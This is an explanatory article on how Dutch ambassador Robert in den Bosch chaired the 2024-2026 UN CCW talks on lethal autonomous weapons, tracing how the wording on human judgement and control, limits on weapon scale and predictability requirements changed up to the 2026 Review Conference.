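# Robert in den Bosch on human control and judgement over autonomous weapons

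## Who is Robert in den Bosch, and in what capacity did he speak?

Robert in den Bosch (born 1960) is a Dutch diplomat who chaired the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. These are roughly defined as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. Nearly all agree that people must keep some judgement and control over such weapons, but they disagree about what that means in practice and whether it requires a new treaty. As chair, in den Bosch had to find wording that every government could accept.

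Robert in den Bosch has been the Netherlands' disarmament ambassador and its permanent representative to the 65-member Conference on Disarmament since September 2022. His official biography, the Government of the Netherlands' *Disarmament Ambassador Robert in den Bosch*, lists law studies at Leiden, entry to the foreign ministry in 1986, tours as a political adviser in Bosnia and Iraq, and nine years on NATO affairs just before his Geneva posting. In an interview for the Government of the Netherlands' *Meet the ambassador*, he called chairing the talks a big honour and autonomous weapons a top priority for his country, which has its own policy on them.

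### The treaty, the consensus rule and the mandate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a general framework and five protocols on particular types of weapon. Its 128 member states, the High Contracting Parties, include all the major military powers. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing to UN member states, in den Bosch said the major powers' membership was an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

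The major powers take part in the talks partly because they cannot be outvoted. The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects, and a majority can only put pressure on those that do. Negotiations over single words can therefore run late into the night. In den Bosch recalled one session on the mandate for these talks that ran so late that the sound technician had gone home and the projection screen began to retract by itself. The diplomats photographed the screen with their phones and continued negotiating from the pictures.

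He chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which began work in 2017. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaigners and academics take part as observers, but only the parties decide. In November 2023 the parties gave the Group its first three-year mandate. The mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) conference report, was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" meant content that a later document might contain. "An instrument" could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left that choice open, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. The parties wanted a report by their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, and preferably a result before the end of 2025.

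Much of the argument concerned three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict:

- Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gun crew may fire on a tank but not on the school bus behind it.
- Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who can destroy one supply lorry only by bringing down an occupied block of flats must hold fire.
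- Under the rule of precautions, they must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. If a bridge carries market traffic by day and none at night, and the delay costs nothing, they should strike at night.

All three depend on facts that can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. A soldier can notice that the bus has moved in front of the tank. The Geneva talks centred on who has to notice such changes, and when, if a machine selects the target.

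### How much of it was his own view?

In den Bosch spoke in two capacities and usually said which. At a conference in Vienna, he spoke "in my capacity as Chair" (*GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*). Before a UN General Assembly committee in 2025, he spoke "in my national capacity" (*UNGA 1C80*), although he was chairing the Group at the time.

In den Bosch gave the clearest statement of Dutch policy in May 2023, before he became chair. In *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*, he told the Group that the Netherlands supported a legally binding document (in den Bosch, 2023). It wanted a ban on systems that cannot comply with IHL, regulation of the rest, and an explicit reference to human judgement and control. Once he was chair, the Netherlands could present its position to the Group in other ways. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group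 of Governmental Experts* lists a working paper on the "human element" from the Netherlands and ten other European states.

The phrase "human judgement and control" later appeared in his drafts as chair. There is little evidence that this was a Dutch preference slipped into a neutral text. In 2023 he was already presenting the idea as a point of broad agreement among delegations.

His main product as chair was the rolling text, a draft set of elements that he revised between rounds of talks. In the 2025 briefing, he described it as his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, opens with a warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. The drafts are good evidence of what he thought 128 governments would accept, but weak evidence of his own convictions.

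He also issued papers and suggestions to prompt discussion among delegations, and these committed him to even less. He told delegates that his "additional suggestions" of August 2026 served only to explore where positions might converge and did not revise the draft elements.

The chair's summaries are a little more personal. At the close of the March 2026 session he promised one "under my own authority", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition. A summary of that kind needs no approval from delegations. It gives his understanding of what they argued, and binds none of them. (The UN does not treat these transcripts as official records. They misspell his name in several ways and turn LAWS into "laws", so the wording of his spoken remarks is approximate.)

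On the last evening of the talks he read into the record an understanding of paragraph 25, which characterizes LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed, and that the Group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. He also said that "specific group of targets" meant a group that the personnel themselves had determined, such as a particular enemy formation. On this reading, a system still falls under the characterization if the personnel set only a category and the system finds the targets within it.

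Here he was interpreting the text on the Group's behalf, and no delegation at the meeting disputed his reading. At the same meeting, Türkiye recorded its own understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct human control.

In den Bosch appears to have spoken in his official role in press interviews too. In the most substantial, with Reuters, he warned about the effect of delay, saying "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026. In den Bosch said that this deadline would realistically be missed and was outside the remit of his talks anyway.

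Even in an interview, In den Bosch spoke mostly as chair and took no side on whether existing law is sufficient. Le Poidevin reported that Russia and the United States, among others, think it is. In den Bosch described, without endorsing it, the opposing argument that new rules must close a gap in accountability because international humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

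The preferences he did express were about process. In the 2025 briefing he said he would rather take extra time to reach a consensus that everybody supports than get a quick fix with little support among militarily significant states. In March 2026 he told delegates that he would "personally see it as a failure" if the Group could report only a good discussion.

### From the first draft to the adopted report

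The Group met formally for 30 days, ten in each year, with many informal consultations in between. These were the main steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The parties agree on the mandate |
| Second session of 2024 | In den Bosch proposes the first rolling text |
| May 2025 | A new version introduces the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 18 December 2025 | Date of the last version before the 2026 sessions |
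| 5 June 2026 | He circulates a revision after the March session |
| 7 July 2026 | That revision becomes the core of a draft final report |
| 11 August 2026 | He circulates his additional suggestions |
| 3 September 2026 | He presents a revised draft report |
| 4 September 2026 | The Group adopts the report by consensus |
| 21 November 2026 | The Review Conference decides on further work |

When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, in den Bosch read out the mandate and, according to the United Nations transcript, added, "Nothing less, but also nothing more." "Nothing less" was aimed at delegations that might have settled for another record of discussions, and "nothing more" at those hoping to start on a treaty. He said he would not ask anyone to "overperform". He skipped the usual general statements because everyone's position was known and the room was free for only 30 more hours.

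Three days later, on 3 September, he explained why he had removed an entire paragraph from the text, as the United Nations transcript records. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. He said that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He gave no opinion on the paragraph's merits and said that it might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted it.

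The following week he presented the adopted report to the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference. In the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he calls the agreed elements "a monumental result" but concedes that they were no single delegation's preferred outcome. The report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group should continue. In March he had planned to make no recommendations.

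Austria, speaking minutes later, thanked him but was much less enthusiastic about the text. It said a few delegations had brought in last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. The Dutch government had meanwhile claimed some of the credit. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen describing an important step that the Netherlands, as chair, "helped shape".

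### Who wanted a treaty, and who stopped it

The report left open whether the elements should now become a binding treaty, which under the CCW would mean a new protocol. Support for negotiations had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) recorded that in September 2025 a group of 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations. By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states prepared to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

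*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals that followed in October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

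Russia and the United States led the resistance. Russia had told the Preparatory Committee that IHL already applied in full and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye had stated in September that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Britain and China asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, without saying whether it should lead to a treaty.

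The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed-door bargaining. Løvold is openly critical of the result and relies in part on what delegates told each other in the corridors. By that account, a clear majority supported a binding protocol at the start of the week. The "protocol" then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

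The Group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028. Jurist and Løvold agree on the main point, that the states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. During the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though Jurist more cautiously describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating it.

The Swiss presidency of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The Swiss view has some merit, because the Group's task has grown from listing elements to drafting the instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, so any party can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

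In den Bosch did not preside over any of this. NPO Radio 1's *Worden de 'killer robots' van Palantir in toom gehouden* (2026) introduced him that week as the Dutch disarmament ambassador, one of the representatives of 128 states in Geneva. In his March interview, he had warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if there was no agreement in November. Løvold urges them to do so at the end of a report on the final night.

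## What did "context-appropriate human judgement and control" mean, and why was it disputed?

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was the rolling text's phrase for the role people must play when a weapon selects its own targets. According to the December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. The draft listed measures by which states should ensure this judgement and control, but did not define the phrase. Delegations therefore argued over each word, and by September 2026 they were also arguing over the word order.

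### What the words meant

Judgement is deciding whether an attack is lawful, given the target, the civilians nearby and the likely effects. Control is the means of making the weapon act on that decision. For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to attack lorries on a supply road. The commander exercises judgement in concluding that only military lorries will use the road before dawn, and control in setting the drone to stop searching at dawn. If the commander sets the timer without considering who uses the road, there is control without judgement. An officer who sees a bus approaching can judge that the attack should stop, but lacks control if the drone cannot be called off.

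Egypt described the relation between judgement and control in much the same way on 1 September 2026, when delegations debated the phrase at length in open session. According to the United Nations transcript, Egypt said that judgement is the basis for deciding that an attack complies with IHL, and that control puts that decision into effect.

"Context-appropriate" allowed the human role to vary with the circumstances. Czechia gave the example of a system that faces many incoming threats and may have to engage a large number of targets in a very short time. No operator could weigh each target. France said the form of control depends on the system, its mission and where it operates, and can range from direct to quite indirect.

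Stop Killer Robots accepted that the measures could vary, but said the amount of judgement and control "should always be the same, which is to say sufficient". If the amount could vary, a government could argue that a fast battle justifies less human judgement, whereas a fixed amount would require it to set tighter limits in advance. The United States instead objected that nobody had explained what "context-appropriate" meant. It proposed replacing the adjective with factors that people should consider in good faith, such as the operational context, human capabilities and limitations, and the characteristics of the weapon.

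It was also unclear how people could control weapons that, by definition, select and attack targets without an operator. They would have to exercise that control in other ways, such as by setting limits beforehand or being able to stop the system. In den Bosch gave delegations a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025. Its title, as listed by Reaching Critical Will, pairs that phrase with "the critical functions of LAWS", the usual term for selecting and engaging targets.

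### From a ban to a need

Campaigners used an older phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude token control, such as an operator having two seconds to press "approve". Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March 2026 session, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

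Many governments agreed, but the United States did not. It maintained that the Group had never accepted the term "human control". Its military directive on autonomous weapons instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In den Bosch's phrase combined the two terms, whether or not he intended it to. According to the United Nations transcript, Sweden reminded the Group in September 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was already a compromise for many states.

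The wording changed repeatedly over the three years:

| Date | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Human involvement and judgement" |
| November 2024 | "Human control and judgement", with a ban on systems that lack it |
| May 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| December 2025 | The same phrase, now something that "is needed" to comply with the law, with no separate ban |
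| June 2026 | "Human judgement and control", with a sentence ruling out any need for constant direct control |
| August 2026 | "Control and human judgement", which people exercise "directly or indirectly" |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgement" in the adopted report |

The largest change of substance was the removal of the ban on weapons that lack human control. Under the November 2024 wording, that lack alone would have made a weapon unlawful. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS instead bases its prohibitions on IHL. It prohibits systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason, and systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A critic of a particular weapon would have to show that it breaks one of these rules, not just that it lacks human control.

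Czechia defended this approach, saying that what matters is whether a system can be used lawfully, whatever autonomous functions it has. The UN leadership wanted a stricter rule. In March 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Group that people must retain judgement and control "in every use of force", according to the United Nations transcript, and recalled the Secretary-General's calls for a ban on LAWS that operate without human control. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because a weapon that nobody controls will often be one whose effects nobody can limit, and the December draft already prohibits the use of such a weapon. But the draft might still allow a very accurate system to operate without human control in an empty desert, which the Secretary-General's ban would rule out.

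According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, In den Bosch also moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, and some observers asked him to strengthen it. Its old position implied that every state already had a duty to keep human judgement and control. The move made it look more like something for states to agree on, which made its purpose clearer but also made it easier to refuse.

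### Why "human" moved

In his suggestions of 11 August 2026, in den Bosch changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer described "control". According to the United Nations transcript, he told the Group that a number of delegations found "human" directly before "control" unclear and ambiguous. He did not name them, but the United States welcomed the change and said it had raised the point before.

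The American argument was about the ordinary meaning of "control". Militaries have for decades built automatic controls into weapons to carry out decisions that people made earlier. For example, a torpedo can shut itself down after a set distance, as its designers and crew intended, without anyone operating it at that moment. On this view, "human control" wrongly suggests that only a person's direct action counts. South Korea also welcomed the new order, and India was comfortable with it.

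Portugal replied that control has to be human too, and that the new wording could be read as allowing control without a human in the loop. Egypt argued that if control comes first, a state might treat a weapon as lawful because its technical controls work, and add human judgement as an afterthought. Austria found the new order illogical because a person has to judge a situation before deciding how much control it needs. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) strongly recommends attaching "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

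In den Bosch had expected this and paired the reversal with a new sentence. It stated that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. This addition satisfied several governments. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Spain and Italy accepted it on much the same condition. Germany also preferred the old order but cared more about the content of the paragraphs. All three had sponsored the 2025 European paper on the "human element", as had France, which supported the new text as it stood.

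The reversal changes little as long as that sentence is there, because a person still has to exercise control. Without the sentence, one machine supervising another could count as control, which Peru said it could not accept. The final negotiations over these paragraphs took place in informal evening meetings, so the public record does not show who made which concessions.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the transcript of the preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, shows that Robert in den Bosch and the United States both described the adopted concept as control and human judgement, without "context-appropriate". France said that the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy said that this control is direct or indirect. The safeguard that Greece, Spain and Italy had relied on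 therefore appears to have remained.

### Is one decision before launch enough?

By September 2026 hardly anyone was asking for constant, direct human control of the weapon. Austria, Ireland and Stop Killer Robots all accepted that this was not required, but they disagreed with other delegations about whether human judgement could end when someone switched the system on.

Ireland thought it could not, and made the most developed proposal. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted the text to require that people keep both the judgement needed to determine that the effects will be lawful and the "capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. It reasoned that the longer a system operates alone, the more time passes between somebody last thinking about the use of force and the force being used. The commander who correctly judged that the supply road would be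 free of civilians until dawn may be badly wrong about next week. Ireland said that existing military practice already met its standard.

Mexico, Brazil, Switzerland and Austria, among others, saw the proposal as a possible compromise. Austria said it could not accept any wording that implied a single prior authorisation was enough, and wanted an explicit reference to changing circumstances. Germany liked most of the Irish sentence but suggested cutting "throughout the operation of the system", because the phrase could still be read as requiring constant oversight. Cutting it would have removed much of what Ireland wanted, because a capacity that exists only before launch does not help if circumstances change afterwards, such as when a bus appears.

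Czechia took a position between the two sides. It said that people can exercise judgement during legal review, testing and preparation, by setting the types of target, the area, the time limits and the conditions for starting and stopping. It also said that a machine may recognise or classify objects, but that people must make the legal assessment and may not pass it to another autonomous system.

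The United States and Russia objected even to the milder sentence in den Bosch had proposed. The United States agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but said that existing law does not require a specific determination of legality and that making one is not always practical. Russia asked who would later decide whether a commander had predicted the effects correctly. It proposed cutting the reference to anticipated effects and saying only that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly in accordance with IHL.

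Russia's question is fair, since a forecast that was reasonable at the time can look careless after a disaster. But the Group had already answered it in 2019, when it wrote that people make these judgements in good faith, on the information available to them at the time. Both the United States and India wanted to reuse that passage. Under its standard, a commander has a defence if a sensible forecast turns out wrong, but not if they made no forecast.

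### A rule, or a way of following other rules?

Türkiye supported human control as a policy but denied that it was a rule of customary law. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, exists only where states behave consistently and do so because they believe the law requires it. Türkiye argued that practice with autonomous weapons is still too new to meet that test. The United States agreed, according to the United Nations transcript. It described control and human judgement as components of complying with IHL and opposed making them a separate standard. Russia insisted on human control but left the methods to each state.

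India had a related concern about the practical measures in the text. It regarded them as examples that could support compliance, and said a state might adopt one or two of them. Earlier in the same debate, Ireland had warned that if the measures became optional, the text would only restate IHL. Ireland said the purpose of the CCW is to explain how general rules work when the technology changes. Switzerland also did not want judgement, control or the measures to look optional.

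The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recorded that several states had pressed in March for binding language covering a weapon's entire life cycle. At that session, Egypt tried to meet both sides by proposing that human judgement and control throughout the life cycle "is required" to ensure compliance with IHL. The duty would have been mandatory, but only as a means of obeying rules that states already accept. This seems a better answer to the American objection than insisting on a free-standing rule, although it would not have satisfied India or Russia, which wanted room to choose the means.

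The same disagreement lay behind an argument over which law the text should mention. In den Bosch had suggested "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Portugal and Human Rights Watch welcomed this because human rights law also applies in armed conflict. The United States feared that the broader wording would make control look like a duty based elsewhere in international law. It proposed referring to international law "applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble. On 3 September, in den Bosch changed the text to match the preamble. According to the United Nations transcript, he pointed out that every party had already accepted that wording.

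Türkiye returned to the question on the last evening, before the adoption. The United Nations transcript shows that it had general reservations about new duties and constant control, and that it explained what these meant for the text. It understood "must" to reflect obligations that a state already had, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. It also understood that a system may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on the record, and nobody responded to it. The statement did not change the text, but Türkiye can refer to it whenever someone cites the report as proof of a duty.

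### Did the vagueness help?

The wording clearly helped to produce an agreement. Spain said it could live with the new word order because some delegations understood "control" differently, according to the United Nations transcript. Mexico and Peru also gave up wording they preferred. Austria and Russia both joined the consensus on the report, but their positions still differed at the preparatory meeting a week after its adoption. Austria declared that humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons, while Russia still left the form of control to each state, according to the United Nations transcript.

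Egypt had warned about this outcome on 1 September. It said that a text that won agreement but no longer safeguarded human judgement and control would not be progress, and that it would be better to admit that more work was needed. After the March session, Varella (2026) had similarly warned in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* against deleting paragraphs for the sake of consensus. Panama complained after the adoption that the report lacked some of the guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. The United States, by contrast, thought the Group had made critical advances in explaining how the two concepts relate to each other and to IHL.

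The phrase has substance because all the parties, including those most opposed to a treaty, accepted that complying with the law takes human judgement. A government therefore cannot easily argue that a sufficiently good machine makes that judgement unnecessary. Leaving the form of control open did little harm, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different forms of control.

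The vagueness about time matters more. A commander might release a system to hunt enemy vehicles across a whole province for a month, with no way to recall it. In Austria's view, one authorisation could not cover the month. A state that shares Russia's view could say that it had chosen its form of control when it programmed the system. Which of them is right depends on IHL itself and on how tightly the rest of the text limits the targets, the area and the duration, because the words "control and human judgement" do not settle it.

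## What limits did his texts set, and what had to be predictable and understood?

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control when they use LAWS, covering the chain of command, the scale of an operation, changes to the mission, deactivation and the choice of targets. The draft also contains duties on testing, training and interfaces. It sets no figures, such as a maximum search area or flight time. Most of the five measures appear to have reached the adopted report in some form. The restriction on targets apparently did not, and a requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable disappeared in the last two days.

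### Command, scale, changes and shutdown

Under the measure on command, states should operate LAWS within a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and give due regard to ethical considerations. If a drone hits the wrong lorry, investigators can then ask a particular officer what they knew when they released the drone. Armenia welcomed the chain of command in the revised report of 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted report no longer mentions ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That clause would have mattered most for lawful attacks that a commander might hesitate to leave to a machine, such as one on retreating conscripts.

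The measure on scale matters most for long missions. The people responsible for a system must be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. To help them do so, the draft names limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system may make on its own. On 3 September, in den Bosch described one of the measures, apparently this one, as essentially the Group's 2023 language with clarifications to make it operational. Delegations had already accepted that language, which probably helped it survive.

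The December draft says that a system must not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters, the limits people have set for it, without human intervention. This includes changes through machine learning during the mission. For example, a drone sent to find artillery in one valley should not move on to the next valley because the first was empty, or learn in flight to identify tractors as artillery.

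Acheson (2026) recorded in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers objected to the word "significantly". Extending a search by 500 metres may be trivial in a desert but disastrous beside a town. In September, in den Bosch changed "substantially" to "material" throughout the text because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is also a matter of degree, but lawyers often use it for a change that would affect a decision, so it at least directs attention to the consequences. The measure survived as paragraph 36(d), which Türkiye interpreted on the last evening.

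The draft lets states choose between making sure that someone can deactivate the system in time and building in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. They can also do both. A drone beyond radio range can therefore comply by carrying a timer, although nobody can then call it off early. This measure appears to have caused less dispute, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the September losses.

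### An illustrative example: how much do limits on scale help?

The figures in this example are invented. A loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target, searches 100 square kilometres. It carries several munitions and attacks anything that matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. Civilian objects that match the profile appear at a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre per hour.

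The expected number of false matches is the rate multiplied by the area and the time. Over half an hour, that is 0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the rate is constant and appearances are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. Over six hours, the expected number rises to 0.6 and the chance to about 45%.

| Mission | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
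|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for half an hour | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 km² for six hours | 0.6 | 45% |
| 25 km² for six hours | 0.15 | 14% |
| 100 km² for six hours, with a narrower profile that one-fifth as many civilian objects match | 0.12 | 11% |
| 25 km² for six hours, with the narrower profile | 0.03 | 3% |

A smaller area, a shorter mission and a narrower profile all reduce the risk in proportion, and they work best together. They also make the weapon less useful militarily, because it will miss some real targets. A cap on engagements limits the number of wrongful strikes but does not make a false match less likely. The original six-hour mission has about a 12% chance of two or more false matches without a cap, but a cap of one engagement would allow at most one wrongful strike.

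Assuming a constant, independent rate simplifies the calculation but is often wrong. If civilian traffic is ten times heavier after dawn, and the last two of the six hours fall in daylight, the expected number of false matches rises to 2.4 and the chance of at least one rises to about 91%. Civilians also travel together. If the same number of vehicles moved in columns of ten, the six-hour mission would have only about a 6% chance of meeting a column, but meeting one would produce ten false matches at once, so the cap would matter far more.

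Ireland made the same point without numbers on 31 August, saying, according to the United Nations transcript, that an operator's assessment of the targets degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. A system that searched a province of 10,000 square kilometres for 30 days would be expected to produce 7,200 false matches. Because the draft sets no figures, a government could still describe that province and those 30 days as its limits.

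Even with tight limits, someone has to know the rate of false matches, which may differ between the test range and the war. A correct match can also lead to an unlawful attack, for example on a tank whose crew is surrendering or one parked beside a full school bus.

### Only military objects, and no people

The December draft would also have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the limit to "military objects" as an earlier version of a rule the ICRC wanted restored. That rule was a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Under IHL, other objects can become lawful targets because of their location, purpose or use, and can lose that status again.

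The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The weapon recognises the bus correctly, but the bus is no longer a lawful target. Such a change in use is much less likely with a warship.

By July 2026, in den Bosch's draft no longer included the restriction. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but said in August that the removal seriously weakened it. The ICRC proposed restoring the restriction among the measures on human judgement and control. Neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch mentions such a restriction when describing the adopted report.

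The restriction would have gone beyond existing law, which made it hard to accept for states that think existing law is enough. Under it, a commander could not send an autonomous weapon to attack a hotel that the enemy uses as a headquarters, even though existing law allows an attack on that hotel. The commander could still use a weapon that a person aims at that particular hotel, so the military disadvantage seems modest compared with the protection for civilians.

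The ICRC also proposed prohibiting LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A machine would have to distinguish active fighters from civilians and from fighters who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC feared that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups or criminals would acquire them. Its ban depends on what a weapon is designed to detect, so it would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even though that weapon kills their crews.

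When the last session opened, Sri Lanka and the Holy See called for a ban on targeting people, according to the United Nations transcript. The Holy See also wanted to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose use could be expected to kill civilians incidentally. That is much stricter than the rule of proportionality. Human Rights Watch supported a ban on targeting people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. The July draft contained no such ban, and the accounts of the adopted report do not mention one.

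### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

In ordinary technical use, a system is predictable if people can tell beforehand what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it performs consistently. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct how it came to strike, and explainable if people can understand why it did so. For example, a drone may recognise tanks correctly in 99 of 100 trials even though nobody knows which features it relies on. It is fairly reliable but not explainable, and its users cannot predict which object it will get wrong next.

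An earlier rolling text called on states to ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. By December 2025, in den Bosch had cut this wording. Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored, arguing that human control is not meaningful without these qualities. Stop Killer Robots argued that without them, people cannot adequately understand a system's effects.

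They succeeded for a time. Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft again contained all four requirements, according to the ICRC, and now applied them to the operation and functioning of the system. The new wording was arguably more demanding, since it is harder to explain how a weapon's software works than what the weapon will do. The ICRC saw the paragraph as a practical way to enforce the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

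When delegations debated the wording on 2 September, Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Australia found it difficult to use terms with separate technical meanings. It supported a qualifier such as "adequately" because it thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. The requirement might be impossible to meet without a qualifier, because no complex weapon is perfectly predictable, but a qualifier lets each government decide for itself what is adequate.

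In den Bosch kept the contested terms the next morning and added an explanation of what they required. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed IHL terms and that interpretations differed, but said the paragraph was very important to many others. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of the four terms. The organization blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say who objected to these terms.

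The remaining duty concerned understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the Preparatory Committee that the measures to reduce risk depend on the condition that it is possible to understand the use of LAWS and their likely effects in different circumstances. The December draft had asked states to ensure that commanders and operators did understand them. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained the change by saying that understanding is difficult to ensure.

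This is true, but armies routinely test whether pilots understand their aircraft before letting them fly. Under the new wording, a state could argue that a clear manual is enough even if the operator has never read it. The weaker wording also seems bad for armies. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium had told the Group in March that commanders, who will answer for mistakes, demand systems with "predictable and controllable effects".

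The loss is smaller for predictability than for traceability. The July draft also prohibited using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which covers any wholly unpredictable weapon. But a weapon can have foreseeable effects and still leave no record of why it struck a particular house. The December draft requires states to investigate possible violations, which is difficult without such a record. Türkiye said on the last evening that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

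### Reviews, testing, training and interfaces

The December draft lists several steps that states should take before they deploy a system and, where applicable, throughout its life:

- **Legal review:** lawyers check whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, and check again after modifications with a significant impact on targeting or effects.
- **Testing:** engineers evaluate the system, including in realistic simulations of the places where forces will use it.
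- **Training and instructions:** commanders and operators learn what the system can and cannot do in the expected circumstances.
- **Interfaces:** the system presents information in a way that people can understand.
- **Bias:** states take measures against unintended bias, including in data sets, and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

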